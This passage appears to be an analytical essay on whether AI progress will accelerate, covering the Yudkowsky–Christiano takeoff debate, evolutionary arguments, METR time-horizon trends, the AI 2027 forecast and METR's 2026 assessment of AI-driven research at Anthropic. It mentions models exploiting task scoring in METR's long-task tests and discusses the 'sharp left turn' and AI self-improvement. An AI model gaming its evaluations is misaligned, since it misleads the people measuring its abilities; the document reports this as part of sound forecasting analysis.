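Yudkowsky argues that returns did not fall steeply by comparing two stages of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier, more ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. He recognises that these names are arbitrary markers and that the steps may differ in size, so he also relies on a chart of brain size over time, which looks straight or bends slightly upwards, and on the record of tools, campfires and throats suited to speech.

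Progress can follow a straight line over time even when returns to effort are falling, if effort is growing. Moore's law held steady while research effort in the chip industry rose 18-fold. Selection pressure on intelligence probably rose too, because the more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their success depended on having better brains than their rivals. Yudkowsky accepts this and considers an extreme case in which the last 1.8 million years contained a thousand times as much selection for intelligence as before.

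Yudkowsky replies with the standard formulas for how mutations spread. Suppose a typical useful mutation once gave its carriers a 3 per cent advantage and later gave only 0.3 per cent. Its chance of spreading to everyone would fall from 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. In a population of 500,000, those that did spread would take about 8,700 generations instead of 875. With a tenth as many successes, each worth a tenth as much, fitness would rise only a hundredth as fast. Evolution would nearly have stopped, which did not happen. He infers that if selection pressure rose greatly, the real distance between human and chimpanzee minds must be greater than the short time suggests, because selection would have achieved far more in that time.

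The formulas measure fitness, not intelligence, which weakens the argument. Yudkowsky admits that the two could diverge under sexual selection, because if everyone wants the cleverest available mate, even a tiny edge can bring many more children. The same problem arises with any rivalry between people, since outwitting a neighbour takes only slightly more intelligence than the neighbour has, however clever both are. Each mutation in a series could therefore give a 3 per cent fitness advantage while adding less intelligence than the one before. Several theories of human brain evolution give this kind of social competition a central role.

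Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, other species would have been catching up with us. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none is so far ahead that it dominates the rest. But humans did have close competitors in the Neanderthals, who survived until about 40,000 years ago and whom modern humans probably helped to eliminate. The evolutionary record is therefore decent evidence against very steeply falling returns, but it doesn't help much in judging whether returns fell more gradually.

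### What selection favoured

Christiano answered the threshold argument in the 2018 essay where he defined slow takeoff. He points out that chimpanzees did not evolve to design technology, do science or build on each other's knowledge. The tasks they did evolve for overlap only partly with the abilities that make humans powerful. Selection had hardly favoured changes that would make chimpanzees better at technology, so he argues it wouldn't be surprising if some simple change made them much better at it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes the passage at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

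On this account, progress is steady in whatever a process selects for and can be abrupt in everything else. For example, manufacturers steadily improved graphics chips for video games, and researchers then discovered that the chips were very good at training neural networks. This discovery suddenly made the chips more valuable to AI researchers, without any jump in their gaming performance.

Christiano adds that human intelligence is extremely good for groups, because they can share what their members learn. Selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less. But AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to improve much more smoothly than it did from chimpanzees to humans.

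We have good biological reasons to think that selection often favoured intelligence only weakly. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other.

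These points weaken the argument about returns as well as the argument for a threshold. If selection only began to favour intelligence strongly in our recent ancestors, then some of their rapid progress came from increased selection pressure, and each unit of pressure produced less progress than we would infer from the dates alone.

### Whether developers would miss a simple improvement

Ngo divides Christiano's answer into two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, meaning skills and knowledge that pass from one individual to another. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue all the simple changes that would make AI much more powerful. Ngo gives the first claim a probability of 50 per cent and the second 30 per cent. If the two were independent, the probability that both are true would be 15 per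 cent. But he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments are speculative and leave out most of what matters.

He considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. Parrots can form words, for instance, but have nothing like a language.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability that this is the main reason | What it would suggest about AI |
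|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could jump even if developers aim at it throughout |
| Selection doesn't directly favour it in such animals | 45% | Christiano is right that the human leap was a peculiarity of evolution |
| It is too complex to evolve before those other skills | 15% | Some abilities could come quickly once AI has the skills they depend on |

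Research by Lewis and Laland on how skills spread supports the first explanation. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the chain breaks, on average, at the tenth copy. At 95 per cent it breaks at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. Steady improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more valuable quite abruptly. But some skills are much easier to copy than others. A species that gets slightly better at copying might first keep the easy skills and then the harder ones, so its whole culture could grow more gradually than this calculation suggests.

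The second explanation relies on culture needing more than one participant. A mutation that helps an animal speak is useless if no other animal understands it, and listeners risk being deceived. Yet many animals help one another, often starting with their relatives, and language could also have begun within families. Ngo still thinks breeders could plausibly produce chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years, so he gives this explanation the highest probability.

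Ngo doubts that aiming at usefulness protects developers from overlooking something important. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critical book about them, in 1969. Ngo also suspects that someone who had never seen culture would not have predicted that it would be so valuable to chimpanzees.

A late discovery could have a larger effect in AI than in most technologies, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose an idea's benefit is proportional to the computing power available. If researchers find the idea now, it improves AI by one unit, and by more as computers improve. If they find it after computing power has grown a hundredfold, it improves AI by a hundred units at once. This argument holds only if ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects. If they can replace each other,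 steady growth in computing power smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. Ngo guesses that AI has moved from replacement towards multiplication, but is very unsure.

Developers may also be unable to specify what they want. They might train AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope it learns broader skills, much as selection for survival eventually produced scientists. Their stated aim of building useful AI would then do little to prevent a jump.

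Christiano's side has a good reply to some of this, which Ngo mentions in a footnote. An animal needs every ability its survival depends on, whereas people can make up for abilities an AI lacks. A model that writes code well but can't decide what to build is still valuable to a programmer. The economic value of AI could therefore grow fairly smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly.

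### A small change with wide effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the same question in an online exchange. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees are of little use for building a nuclear plant because their intelligence isn't general. The plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal evolved to understand. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, yet they can master all those fields. Because selection adds only a limited number of genes in a few million years, he concluded that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain can open up many fields at once. He considered this a fact about possible minds, regardless of what selection favoured.

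Yudkowsky accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away the exceptions. In his essay, Christiano assumes that an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would have nearly as much effect on the world. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" of humans and much less than 10 per cent of the effect. He also said that no company had 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value.

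These examples show that a nearly complete design may be nearly worthless. But memorable successes are a poor sample for judging how often this happens. Most products, including most cars, phones and language models, have slightly worse predecessors that sold fairly well.

Yudkowsky conceded that the growth of general ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it, and that GPT-3 had a shallow kind of generality that no animal at a similar stage had. He also found it very plausible that AI would first become general at a lower level of sophistication than humans did. But he denied that this would make the takeoff slow, because developers could then give the new system a hundred times as much computing power. Human evolution has no parallel to this, since no ape could grow a brain a hundred times as large in a few months.

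Experience since then supports Christiano on usefulness. Even if engineers at Anthropic overestimate how much AI helps them, a chimpanzee could not have given a laboratory comparable help. AI has become useful well before being able to do all of a researcher's work. A later design could still bring a sudden gain in generality, the possibility Yudkowsky cared about most.

### When learning began to accumulate

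In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods that had made it behave as people wanted stop working. People who defend this prediction often point to humans. Natural selection built brains over hundreds of millions of years, and those brains then acquired new abilities far faster than genes could have supplied them.

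Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Human culture began to preserve some of what people learned, while nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

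On this account, almost everything that brains learned was lost until humans found a way to keep some of it, so no brain had to become suddenly more intelligent. Developers avoid this waste by putting much of their computing power into training a large model and saving the result.

AI developers start each new model largely from scratch, but Pope notes that avoiding this would gain them little because each model uses so much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have used only a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering everything they learned would help slightly, whereas the gain from human culture was enormous.

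Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI did AI research or kept improving its own training data. He argues that forecasters should study those processes directly, because the human leap isn't evidence about them.

Critics replied that other animals also pass on what they learn. Young lions learn to hunt by watching adults, and chimpanzees learn to use tools from other chimpanzees, yet neither species has built a civilisation. Something else must explain the human case, and nobody is sure what. Language is an obvious candidate, because it lets people learn about fighting a lion without having to fight one. Larger groups, competition within them and selection for less aggressive people may also have contributed.

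Culture may have a threshold too. Suppose each generation discovers five useful things and keeps 90 per cent of what it inherited. The culture's knowledge then levels off at about 50 things. If each generation keeps 99 per cent, the limit is about 500, and if it loses nothing, knowledge grows without limit. So even if Pope is right that culture caused the leap, a small change in brains could still have set it off, and his explanation doesn't refute the threshold argument as completely as he suggests.

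Other critics argue that AI does have a bottleneck like the one Pope describes. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month would come out knowing more mathematics, but a language model with fixed weights would not. If developers found a stable way for general AI systems to keep learning from their own work, progress might jump. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, went from knowing only the rules to superhuman play within hours. But chess has a perfect test of success, which most work lacks. Sceptics of this scenario add that learning from one's own work is just one of many things AI does inefficiently, so there is no particular reason to expect improvement all at once.

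So far developers have been removing this bottleneck gradually. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents kept their improvements from one round to the next, but left the weights of their language models unchanged. Time horizons grew faster once developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own attempts, but the speedup was far smaller than a 100,000-fold leap. A leap that large would require AI systems to be losing vastly more of what they learn than they keep, and nobody has shown that they are.

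### Observers on lucky planets

The evolution anchor may be too low because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it, so its evolution on Earth doesn't show how likely it was. Shulman and Bostrom ask how this affects other arguments that start from the fact that intelligence evolved here. They compare two possibilities. In one, brains can improve smoothly up to the human level, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, human-level intelligence takes extraordinary luck and evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

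Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-indication assumption, people should regard themselves as a random choice from all the observers who might have existed. They should therefore favour theories with more observers, and conclude that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that this settles the question with almost no reference to the fossil record, which some people find objectionable. The self-sampling assumption instead compares people only with observers who actually exist. It doesn't favour theories just because they contain more observers, so other evidence is needed to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

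Some of that evidence comes from timing. Yudkowsky imagines many people who each try to pick five locks in five hours, although every lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed by luck will have spent about as long on a lock that normally takes ten hours as on one that normally takes 100, because anyone who spent longer on either ran out of time. Similarly, if evolution had to get through several very improbable steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly across the history of the few planets where they all happened.

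If there were five such improbable steps in the Earth's 4.5 billion years, they would be about 750 million years apart on average. A given step would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of taking less than five million years, and about a 5 per cent chance of taking less than 50 million. The passages from *Australopithecus* to modern humans and from mouse-like ancestors to humans were therefore both probably too quick to contain one. An improbable step could easily lie further back, for instance at the origin of life or of complex cells.

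In a set of slides, Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence independently, starting from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Evolution is unlikely to have been extraordinarily lucky each time, so reaching their level of intelligence from that ancestor must be relatively easy. He sees three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence is also relatively easy to reach from there, the step from animals like these to humans is improbable, or the ancestor had a rare kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

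The timing makes it unlikely that the last step was improbable, but it isn't evidence against a lucky ancestor. If the flatworm's brain happened to be exceptionally easy to improve, we can infer little from its descendants' smooth progress about how easily other kinds of mind improve. AI researchers would have to find that out from their own systems.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is still compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, unless one accepts the self-indication assumption. But the evidence rules out many specific ways that could be true, so evolution should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

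The comparison between humans and chimpanzees holds up fairly well against this problem, because both species exist and the period it covers is too short for enormous luck to have played a hidden part. The argument that other species should have been catching up is weaker. The first species to build a civilisation on a planet will still have no equals a few thousand years later, because no other species could have evolved that quickly. This would be true whether returns to intelligence were rising or falling.

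### Evidence about minds and evidence about search

One can reject natural selection as a description of AI research and still use its products as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom quote Moravec's comparison with flight, in which birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before engineers managed it. That conclusion didn't depend on believing that aircraft would evolve by natural selection. But engineers could learn very little from birds about how quickly aircraft would get faster, because that depended on engines, money and wars.

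The threshold argument is mostly of the first kind. Humans show that a modest change to one sort of brain can greatly widen what it can do, however the change came about. How abruptly AI would cross such a threshold depends much more on the development process, including what developers aim for, how often they test and how large their steps are. Christiano's objection applies here, and Yudkowsky's observation about possible minds doesn't rebut it.

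The speed at which natural selection improved brains depends on both the difficulty of the task and how capable selection is, so any estimate of returns based on that speed depends on the process too. Yudkowsky tries to separate the two factors by assuming that intelligent engineers can do whatever blind selection can do, and more easily. Selection took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*, so he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have.

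His assumption limits how hard each part can be for engineers, but not how the two compare. The first part could be a thousand times as easy for engineers as for selection and the second only slightly easier. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible but unlikely without a specific reason to expect it. If it happened, he says he would infer that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. AI has in fact developed in a very different order from human evolution. Language models could write programs and solve hard mathematical problems before any robot could move through a forest as well as a chimpanzee.

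Human research is closer to AI research as a process, since people and AI systems can both plan, read and design experiments, but the evolution of our ancestors is closer in subject, because it concerns the improvement of minds. Advocates of fast takeoff who rely on human evolution but set aside the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research therefore have to explain why similarity of subject matters more. Otherwise they can fairly be accused of inconsistency, as can people who infer slow AI progress from the slowness of evolution but dismiss the human leap as a peculiarity of how selection works.

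## Whether AI progress is now speeding up

Economic history and human evolution are only indirect evidence about AI progress, but there are now several years of direct measurements. Most of them show AI improving faster since 2024 than before. This doesn't entirely refute the exponential premise, because a trend can shift once to a faster constant rate. If AI were driving its own progress as fast-takeoff arguments describe, the rate should keep rising, and AI should be causing the rise.

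### How fast time horizons double

METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. At a 50 per cent success rate, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR fitted exponential curves to different parts of the record. The last column of the table applies each growth rate to a 12-hour horizon.

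| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | A 12-hour horizon, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 44 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 83 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold | 206 hours |

The forecasts differ almost fivefold after one year. The fastest rate is probably a little too high, because METR later corrected its analysis and lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

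A single change of pace would also make the doubling time seem to shrink steadily down the table. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every three months afterwards. A curve fitted to data from 2024 onwards would show only the fast period, while one starting in 2023 would include one slow year and one starting in 2019 would include five. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox sees two such trends in the chart, with the faster one starting during 2024.

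The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that horizons will be doubling every seven months again by 2027. It mentions the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and Ord's view that recent models improved mainly by using more computing power on each task. Developers can multiply their spending per task for a while, but eventually each task costs more than it is worth.

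### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR's tasks are now too short to show whether the faster trend is continuing. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have reached about that level.

METR's time-horizon estimates were already uncertain for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first gave the model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits to the results, doubling the length of a task near the model's limit lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points, so an error of ten points in the measured rate changes the time horizon by a factor of two. When a test contains few long tasks, one or two lucky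 results can cause an error of that size. METR thought the upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5, more than 20 hours, was probably noise.

The uncertainty has grown since then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated the horizon of the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR also reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate, because the model had exploited the scoring. A correction lowered METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

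Fox argues that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve and not worry about whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. This is reasonable for an error that small, less than half a doubling. But a range of 5 to 61 hours is wide enough to hide a slowdown or a further acceleration.

### A step up and a continuing rise

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less affected by the shortage of long tasks because it combines results from many tests. A straight line on the index roughly corresponds to exponential progress, since Cunningham and colleagues found that each extra point requires about the same percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A line it later fitted to scores from September 2024 to September 2026 had a slope of 14 points a year. The index therefore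 began rising faster in 2024 and has stayed close to that rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to part of the data and scored it on how well it predicted the rest, so that a more flexible curve wouldn't score better just by fitting noise. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

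An acceleration caused by the introduction of reasoning models is harder to extrapolate, because developers can introduce them only once, although they can go on improving them. An index that gains 8 points one year and 15 the next has accelerated, but those two years are not enough to tell whether it will then gain 15 points every year, or 28 and then 53.

A growth rate that rises for several years may still be approaching a fixed limit. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as its share of the total rose.

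A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. One company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.4-fold and 8-fold over the next three years, although each company's growth rate stays constant. The combined rate approaches tenfold but never exceeds it.

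### The shrinking doublings in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. One of the forecasting models behind it extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. The modellers gave substantial weight to a superexponential version, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

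They had two reasons to expect this. First, someone able to manage a two-month project already has most of the skills for a four-month one, so later doublings might be easier. Second, an AI that could do tasks of any length better than people would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. But the second argument doesn't show when the horizon would become infinite, and it is little help in predicting how the horizon behaves before then.

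At first this forecast seemed accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, from the same month, reported that OpenAI's newest models matched the project's faster curve rather than the old seven-month trend. But a few months of results couldn't show whether the doubling time was shrinking continuously or had changed only once.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the model. One of the main problems it identified was that the starting horizon had little effect on the forecast. This follows from the equation, as the next table shows. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the target is 2,000 hours, about a working year.

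| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 49 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 17 | 76 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |

If every doubling of an AI's time horizon takes equally long, an AI that starts at one second takes more than four years longer than one that starts at an hour. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it takes only ten months longer, because the infinitely many doublings add up to 45 months whatever the starting point. The forecast date therefore depends little on the evidence about what AI can do and mostly on the assumed 10 per cent.

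titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly when projected backwards. This leaves open whether doubling times will shrink in future. But it means the superexponential forecast needed support from some argument about the causes of progress, and the model's authors had not given a strong one.

The AI Futures Project revised the model after the critique and replaced it in December 2025. The new version represents coding work, compute for experiments, and "research taste" (the ability to choose promising ideas), and calculates how each would change as AI took over research. Doublings can still get easier, but the size of this effect is an uncertain input, and the feedback from automation is modeled separately instead of being included in a single curve. The project's forecast date for the full automation of coding moved about three years later, mainly because AI speeds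 up research less before then in the new model.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

That last assumption now looked testable, because Anthropic let METR examine its research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal test scores, computing power, staffing, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged Anthropic to be improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

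Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, known as the AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore gained about as much in one year as in the previous two.

The earlier period in this comparison begins around when Epoch's index sped up in 2024, so if METR is right, Anthropic's acceleration comes on top of that one. Continuing acceleration would at first look like a second rise, though two separate changes could also produce it. METR adds that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

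METR's estimates of the speed-up also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than they did. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace is weak evidence about AI progress as a whole.

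Another objection, from Ord, is that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that the later slope is only about 1.4 times as steep after allowing for this. Mythos Preview also stands out in Anthropic's own earlier figures. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen along a line of 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about one point above the line.

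Three unreleased models make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a single jump. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that the public models alone could fit one jump on an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal ones rule this out. They raised the estimated speed-up from the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported with its Haiku 5.5 model to METR's 1.9. The increase is modest, and nobody outside Anthropic can test the unreleased models.

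Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

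There is some reason to trust METR. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. METR could also disclose when its conclusions relied on censored material. But Anthropic withheld a few items even from METR and excluded some topics from the interviews. Outsiders can check the public scores and the reasoning about them, but they have to take most of the rest on trust.

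### How much of the speed-up AI caused

A faster pace supports the argument for self-improvement only if AI is causing it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. At that share, if Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times what it was before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

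METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that training compute hadn't begun to grow faster. Rodriguez says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI being the cause, since Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at about the time the scores began to rise faster. But matching timing and the removal of a few rival explanations are fairly weak evidence for a number as specific as 80 per cent, and METR stresses that it is uncertain.

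Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and a more productive individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

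Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but AI-written code could easily take more lines to do the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

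Doubling a company's pace of progress is harder than it appears from these figures. METR had expected that AI would need to raise other inputs by a remarkable amount to clearly accelerate progress, because progress also depends on training compute and research has diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent progress to software. If the other half continues at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

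Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a formula that shows how much extra labour this would take:

software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much research labour if R&D compute, the computing power that researchers use for experiments, stays the same. If the company increases compute in step with labour, it needs only three times as much of each.

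In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to do the second, because researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them. Taking this into account, he concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. The numbers above lead to a similar conclusion. Tripling labour alone would raise software progress by 83 per cent and total progress by 41 per cent, well short of doubling it.

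METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because chips for experiments are a separate input. Whether those chips count as a rival explanation depends on the question being asked. Anthropic may have bought them because AI made experiments more worthwhile, in which case AI still set off the acceleration. But if the question is whether software could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, their contribution has to be counted separately. In this example, tripling compute without extra labour would raise total progress by 32 per cent. The last 27 points of the doubling require both extra compute and extra labour, so no single percentage describes AI's share.

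### What the companies report

Anthropic had committed in advance to take further steps to protect its models and monitor their use inside the company once AI doubled the pace of its research progress. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a doubling, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the speed-up might exceed a doubling.

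METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the data, so the private estimate could not justify a confident claim that the threshold had or had not been crossed. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

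Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on the day METR published. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

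Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research Claude carries out from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. The estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects while the others still determined the date of the next model.

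OpenAI's evidence is harder to turn into a growth rate. According to therandomarchivist's personal blog post *2027*, OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement in its system card of 17 November 2026. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reached that level if it helped each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. The rating is therefore OpenAI's judgement, based on its own tests, of how useful a model is. It does not show whether OpenAI now improves its models twice as fast as before or only slightly faster.

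OpenAI has also published a more useful measure of pace, the perplexity of its models after pretraining. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company showed how these figures had improved over time and asked other companies to publish theirs. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Since a company can use the same text for years, the measure doesn't run out of hard tasks as METR's does. But it misses everything models learn after pretraining, when reasoning models made most of their gains.

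### Slow progress on real work, and rising costs

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasters rely too much on tests with clear answers. In September 2026 he argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process at OpenAI and that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, published the essay and summarises two further arguments from it: that because of diminishing returns, each gain in AI's ability should speed up research less than the one before, and that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money.

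METR's report, published two months later, contradicts the claim about acceleration, at least for one company. Naam has since made a narrower case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI. The records show how long a real research task can be before AI's success rate falls below 80 per cent. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

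This evidence is valuable because real research includes vague goals, unfinished code and results that nobody can grade automatically. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may give the models harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

Naam and METR could both be right. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made important contributions alone. A researcher who gives an AI twenty half-hour tasks in a day can get much more done even if it fails at every task lasting a week. But this help is limited by how fast people can think of tasks and check results, and a self-sustaining acceleration would also require progress on the longer tasks. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail about its internal use of AI, so the two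 analyses mostly describe different companies.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but Noahpinion reports that they found each unit of progress has cost more research spending than the last. For example, a company that triples its spending and doubles its pace pays 50 per cent more for each step. Moore's law held for decades despite similarly rising research costs because the chip industry kept adding researchers.

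Rising costs matter most for how long an acceleration lasts. If it came from companies raising their spending faster, it will end when investors refuse to fund further increases. If AI does more and more of the research, progress could keep accelerating even though each step is expensive, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further progress.

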